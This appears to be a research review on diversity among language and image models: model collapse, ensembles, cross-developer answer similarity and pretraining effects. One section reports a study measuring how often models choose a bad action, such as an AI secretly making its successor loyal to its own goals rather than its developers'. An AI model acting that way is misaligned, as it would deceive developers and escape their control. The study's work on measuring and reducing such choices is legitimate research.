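In these experiments, one model teaches another once. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, studied groups of siblings that repeatedly train on text written by the whole group. A model that trains on its own output tends to get worse and lose variety, which researchers call model collapse. Hodel and West wanted to know whether this would happen less in a group.

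They made 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small base model, either OPT-125m or GPT-2, and divided the same 800,000 tokens of Wikipedia text equally among them, so each of 16 models got 50,000. After fine-tuning on its share, each model wrote continuations of the passages in it. The researchers pooled and shuffled the continuations, divided them equally among the models and trained the models on them. There were ten rounds of training, and only the first used real text. In Subramaniam and colleagues' multi-agent fine-tuning, by contrast, each model kept learning from its own selection of answers.

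The test was how well each model predicted a fixed set of real Wikipedia text that it hadn't trained on, measured by

perplexity = exp(average of −ln P(next token))

A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Hodel and West averaged the perplexity over the models in a group, and then over all the rounds so far. They defined the best level of diversity as the number of models with the lowest average.

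A single model was best over the first three rounds for OPT and the first two for GPT-2, but four models were best over all ten rounds for both. The single model deteriorated quickly after a good start, while the group of 16 started badly but improved. With larger versions of OPT and GPT-2, the best number over ten rounds was 16, the largest number tested. Replacing 10% of the generated text with real text in each round helped the single model most, but hardly changed which number was best.

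To explain this, Hodel and West compare two distances:

distance(training text, real text) − distance(model, real text)

If the result is well below zero, the training text is better than what the model already knows, and more of it helps. This happens in the first round, when all the text is real, so the single model benefits from having the most. In later rounds, a single model trains only on its own output, which repeats its mistakes and adds new ones, so more training makes it worse. Each model in a group gets less generated text, and some of it comes from siblings that learned from other passages, so it may contain something the model lacks. As the number of rounds grows, these advantages increasingly outweigh the disadvantage of starting with less real text.

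They devised this explanation to fit the results, but some checks support it. Giving a single model less text didn't prevent the decline, and neither did using two copies both trained on the full set. The benefit therefore seems to require models that learned different things.

The study doesn't show that the siblings stayed different. It defines diversity as the number of models, and after the first round they all trained on random shares of the same pool. They then differed only in their earlier training and the passages they continued. The spread of perplexities across models and passages narrowed in every group between the first round and the last. It also narrowed for the single model, so some of the narrowing must have a cause other than siblings becoming alike. Exchanging text could help a group by spreading what each model has learned, but the same spreading could make the models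 less useful as checks on one another.

Hodel and West also tried pairs of models that were first fine-tuned on the same text. OPT models had consistently lower perplexity when paired with a GPT-2 model than with another OPT, and GPT-2 models likewise did better with an OPT partner. Since the fine-tuning text was the same, this extra benefit came from the partner's different base.

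## Do different base models give more diversity?

Hodel and West's models gained more from a partner with a different base than from one with the same base, even when both partners were fine-tuned on the same text. If a new base adds something that fine-tuning can't, it makes sense to build an ensemble from different bases. Researchers measured the benefit of doing so for image models several years ago. The evidence for language models is less encouraging, because models from different developers often give similar answers.

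### Image models with different pretraining

In *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (2020), Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues built ensembles for 19 image tasks, each with only 1,000 training examples. For each kind of ensemble, they usually fine-tuned 60 networks per task, then added networks to the ensemble one at a time, choosing the one that most improved its predictions on held-out images.

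Some ensembles started from one pretrained network, and their fine-tuning runs differed only in random seed, in settings such as the learning rate, or in how they distorted the training images. Other ensembles started from several pretrained networks. These networks included 15 "generalists", which differed only in the random seed of their pretraining, and 244 "experts", each pretrained on a different part of a large image collection. The table shows average accuracy over the 19 tasks for networks with the ResNet-50 design.

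| What varied | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (a single network) | 70.6% |
| Fine-tuning: picture distortions | 73.7% |
| Fine-tuning: random seed | 74.9% |
| Fine-tuning: settings | 75.6% |
| Pretraining: part of the data (experts) | 76.4% |
| Pretraining: random seed (generalists) | 76.5% |
| Pretraining: experts and generalists together | 76.8% |
| Experts and generalists, plus picture distortions | 77.6% |

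Varied pretraining did better than varied fine-tuning, and combining the two did best. But the best ensemble from a single pretrained network was already 5.0 points more accurate than a single network, and varied pretraining added only another 1.2. The advantage was larger on unfamiliar images, averaging 2.2 points on altered versions of the ImageNet photographs.

Some of the experts' advantage may come from quality rather than diversity, because the researchers used a quick test to pick the pretrained networks that best suited each task. The generalists are a cleaner comparison, since they all learned from the same data. Their ensemble beat the best ensemble from a single pretrained network by 0.9 points, which fits the modest advantage Sadrtdinov and colleagues found for five checkpoints over one.

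Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, studied which differences in training matter most. They collected 82 image models and compared a standard ResNet-50 with the others. They mostly used models that scored between 74% and 78% on ImageNet, so that differences in accuracy wouldn't distort the results. For each pair, they counted the pictures that exactly one of the two models got right. This number was lowest when the second model was the same network retrained from new random weights. It was higher when the training settings differed, then higher still for a different architecture, a different training objective and a different dataset, in that order.

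The ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 76.5%. ALIGN, which was trained on a separate, much larger dataset with a different objective, had 75.5%. Together they reached 83.4%, with 29% fewer errors than the ResNet-50 alone. Pairs like this worked well partly because, when only one model was right, it tended to be the more confident one, so the pair usually gave its answer. CLIP was also better at recognising man-made things, while the ResNet-50 was better at nature. Even a version of CLIP that was only 63.3% accurate raised the ResNet-50's accuracy by 1.5 points.

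The ALIGN result doesn't show how much a new base contributes by itself. ALIGN differed from the ResNet-50 in its data and objective, and only the ResNet-50 had trained directly on ImageNet's labels. Fine-tuning both models on the same labelled pictures might make their mistakes more alike. Mustafa and colleagues fine-tuned all their networks on the same task and found a much smaller benefit from varied pretraining.

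These results suggest that a second base model is most useful when its training differs from the first's. Retraining with the same recipe produces new weights, but the model still learns from the same examples with the same objective.

### Different developers, similar answers

Language models from different companies differ in their weights and usually in their architecture and fine-tuning data, but they can still give very similar answers to open-ended requests. Jiang and colleagues compared models' answers to 100 such requests, taken from real conversations with a chatbot. DeepSeek-V3's answers had an average similarity of 0.82 with those of a large Qwen model from Alibaba, and 0.81 with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

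Models repeated themselves even more. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. The researchers also pooled the 1,250 answers that 25 models gave to each request. The 50 answers that were most alike came from about 8 different models on average.

Schaeffer and colleagues point out that there is nothing to compare this figure of 8 with. The 50 answers would all come from one model if every model had a completely distinct way of answering, and from about 22 models if the answers gave no clue to which model wrote them. But nobody knows what the figure would be for 25 independent writers.

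They also built a stricter baseline for the similarity scores, using pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request. For example, one answer might compare time to a river and the other to a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, depending on how they sorted answers into ideas. In the original study, 61.2% of pairs scored above 0.8, which is 1.9 to 3.1 times the baseline share.

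So the models do seem to repeat ideas, but the 61.2% comes from pairs of answers by the same model, so it doesn't measure how alike different models are. The lowest average similarity between different models was 0.71. Schaeffer and colleagues found about the same similarity between answers with different ideas, so this score isn't evidence that those models produce similar ideas.

Counting the ideas themselves is more informative. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about time, and had another model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. For this request, switching between those companies' models would rarely produce a different main idea. But answers about time were among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

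Better prompts can increase diversity, though more within a model than between models. One prompt told the models they were poets known for startling imagery. By one measure of how many independent directions the answers vary in, this raised diversity within a model by 66% and the diversity of the models' average answers by 26%. Another measure showed no clear gain between models.

Whether 80.5% is high also depends on what people would write, since "time flows like a river" is a very old idea. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but discarded them because they suspected chatbots had written most of them.

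Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, did compare models with humans. They chose 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Each prompt had about three human answers. They then collected 50 answers to each prompt from each of 23 open models from five families.

| Two answers to the same prompt from | Average similarity |
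|---|---|
| The same model | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

Using two models instead of one therefore closes about half the gap between a single model and two people. In 12 of the 13 languages, answers from different models were more alike than answers from different people. The exception was Basque, where people's answers were more alike. Out of 253 pairs of models, 245 gave answers that were more alike than people's. The other eight pairs all included one of two very small models, which often wrote nonsense in languages other than English.

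The result for a single model is solid, since it held with two other ways of turning text into numbers and with a count of shared four-character strings. Davey and colleagues report the comparison between different models with only one of these methods. The models' answers were also about four times as long as the human ones. Cutting every answer to 500 characters made little difference to the result for a single model, but the researchers don't report the same check for different models. Chatbots also tend to use a similar tone and layout, so some of the 0.750 could reflect style.

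### Do separate bases make the same mistakes?

Models that write similar metaphors don't necessarily make similar mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked at errors instead. He asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. For each model and question, he calculated

error = forecast probability − outcome

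where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Spiro concludes that the three models behave like a single forecaster with some noise added.

Some of the questions were settled as early as 2019, so the models may have learned the answers in training. Spiro flagged the 27% of questions on which all three models were very confident and right. The average correlation was 0.78 without these questions and 0.77 with them, so this kind of leakage probably doesn't explain the result.

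There is a more serious problem with the measure. Both errors contain the same outcome, which makes them correlated even if the forecasts have nothing in common. Suppose two forecasters ignore the questions and pick every probability at random between 0 and 1, independently of each other. If half of the answers are yes, the outcome has a variance of 1/4 and each set of forecasts has a variance of 1/12. The correlation between their errors is then

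(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75

This is almost as high as the average for the three models. Good forecasters show this effect too, because a surprising event makes all of them wrong in the same direction. Spiro compares his results with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in earlier research, but the comparison is fair only if those researchers calculated errors in the same way on similar questions.

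All three models also overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. This could be a real shared bias, but cautious forecasters who stay near 50% will do the same whenever most answers are no. A better test would compare each model's forecast with a good human forecast made with the same information, to see how far the models differ from it and whether they do so in the same direction.

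The forecasting study therefore adds little to Kim and colleagues' evidence from exam questions. That evidence is harder to interpret because the questions include tempting wrong options, so it is still unclear how much using a second base model reduces shared mistakes in language models.

### Why separate bases might agree

Jiang and colleagues' suggested explanations are that developers share data sources or train on text written by other models. Spiro's are overlapping training data, similar preference tuning and similar architectures. Neither study tests these explanations, but experiments designed for other purposes provide some evidence.

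Shared training data can make models alike, as it did for the separately trained Pythia models that Kishino and colleagues compared. The base models in *The One-Word Census* also shared many favourite answers before fine-tuning. But base models from different developers don't share every favourite, as Fortier and colleagues found with metaphors about time.

Training different base models on another model's answers can also make them more alike. This happened in Maiya and colleagues' character training, and when Bhatia and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models on GPT-3.5's answers. These experiments don't show how much of the similarity between commercial models comes from such training, and most companies don't publish enough about their data for outsiders to find out.

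There is less evidence for preference tuning. In Murthy and colleagues' study, a shared reward model may have made Llama and Qwen more similar, but only on one measure. Fortier and colleagues found that answers were already quite uniform before preference tuning, but they measured only the variety within each model.

These causes can also reinforce one another. If one model's answers end up on the web, other developers pretrain on them. For a convincing test, researchers could pretrain base models on separate text, then fine-tune them on either the same data or different data, with and without other models' answers included. Fine-tuning on the same data would show how much the differences between the bases matter. Using different data would then show how much more the models can differ.

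How much diversity a new base model would add probably depends on why existing models are similar. If the main cause is shared web data, a second base trained on much the same websites may add little, and fine-tuning on unusual data might do more. If the main cause is developers' fine-tuning data, someone could try to get more diversity by fine-tuning two public base models without using another model's answers.

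### Changing the pretraining and keeping the fine-tuning

Few groups can afford to pretrain several language models for an experiment, but two recent studies did this and then fine-tuned the models in the same way.

Estève, Servan and colleagues (2026), in *A Diversity Diet for a Healthier Model*, pretrained small French models for tasks such as sorting sentences and labelling words. They made pairs of datasets of about the same size, one sampled at random and the other chosen for a more varied vocabulary, and pretrained a model on each. They then tested the models both by freezing the pretrained weights and training only a small classifier on top, and by fine-tuning all the weights.

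The largest difference was on MEDIA, a language-understanding task with 152 classes, for the pair pretrained on about 150 million words. With frozen weights, the model with the varied vocabulary scored 61.5 and the other scored 51.9. After full fine-tuning, both scored 82.4. Across six tasks and three pairs of models, neither kind of pretraining data had a clear advantage after full fine-tuning.

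Fine-tuning on fewer than 14,000 sentences evidently made up for what one of the bases had lacked. The two models may still differ, since the researchers didn't check whether they made the same mistakes. But when someone compares frozen models to choose a varied set of bases, some of the differences they find will probably disappear in fine-tuning.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, found a lasting difference. They compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models whose pretraining text differed in what it contained about AI. For two of the models, they made about 1% of the text synthetic documents describing AIs behaving either well or badly in high-stakes situations.

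They then gave the models choices between two actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The table shows how often each base model chose the bad action when told it was an AI assistant. The added documents described situations like those in the first set of questions. The second set of questions came from other sources.

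| Pretraining text | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, with most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same SFT, on 2.15 million conversations, and the same DPO, on 270,000 pairs of answers. When the prompt told them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with ordinary pretraining chose the bad action 34% of the time on the first set of questions, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining data included text about well-behaved AIs. A small part of the pretraining data therefore had a large effect that remained after a lot of identical fine-tuning.

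The other added documents had a less predictable effect. The model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs chose the bad action more often than the ordinary model before fine-tuning, but less often afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. A difference between base models can reverse during fine-tuning, so testing the base models doesn't reliably predict how the fine-tuned models will differ.

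A difference in fine-tuning data could plausibly explain the contrast with the French models. Estève and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the same tasks they tested them on. The safety examples in Tice and colleagues' fine-tuning data were mostly about refusing dangerous or offensive requests, and had little to do with an AI that seeks power or deceives its developers. In the research on values, too, the base model's influence lasted mainly on traits that the fine-tuning data didn't address.

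Tice and colleagues' results have important limits. They trained each model only once, and they tested the models by having them choose between two written options instead of acting. They also didn't use RLVR or other reasoning training, which might have changed the models more. The model trained on text about well-behaved AIs was also slightly less capable in general, averaging 45% on seven standard tests compared with 49% for the ordinary model. The study shows that changing the pretraining data can produce models with different values, but it doesn't show that those models would catch each other's factual errors.

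### Continued pretraining

A developer can get much of this effect without pretraining a new model from scratch. In continued pretraining, a finished base model trains further on new text, still predicting the next token. Tice and colleagues tried this with a billion tokens, half from the documents about well-behaved AIs and half from text the model had already trained on. After the usual fine-tuning, this model chose the bad action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on such documents throughout pretraining.

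The continued pretraining used fewer tokens than the SFT that followed it, which used about 4 billion. It therefore differs from fine-tuning mainly in the kind of text and in coming before the chat training, not in the amount of data. Two developers could continue pretraining the same public base on different documents and get models that differ in ways people might otherwise attribute to separate bases. Enough text of a new kind can also move a model far from its original, as happened with CodeGemma in Oyama and colleagues' map.

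Continued pretraining takes much less compute than full pretraining. Each full run in Tice and colleagues' study used roughly 550 billion tokens and took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a powerful Nvidia chip. Continued pretraining on a billion tokens, less than 0.2% as many, would take about 40 hours if the time per token were the same. It may take longer because this stage probably uses longer passages.

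Pretraining on less data can also reduce the compute needed for new base models. Estève and colleagues spent 483 H100 hours on each of their small models, compared with 1,775 for one pretrained on their full dataset, and after fine-tuning, the models trained on less data did about as well on most tasks. With the compute for one full run, they could train three of these smaller-data bases, each on a different part of the data. Mustafa and colleagues' results with experts suggest that such bases could make a good ensemble, but those results come from images.

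Repeating the pretraining with a new random seed costs as much as the original run. Mustafa and colleagues got a useful gain from it with images, but it seems a poor use of money for a language model, given how alike the Pythia models were. Most people who want a second base model will download one that another developer has already trained. They can choose one with a different architecture or made for another language, but they usually can't tell how much its training data overlaps with the first model's.
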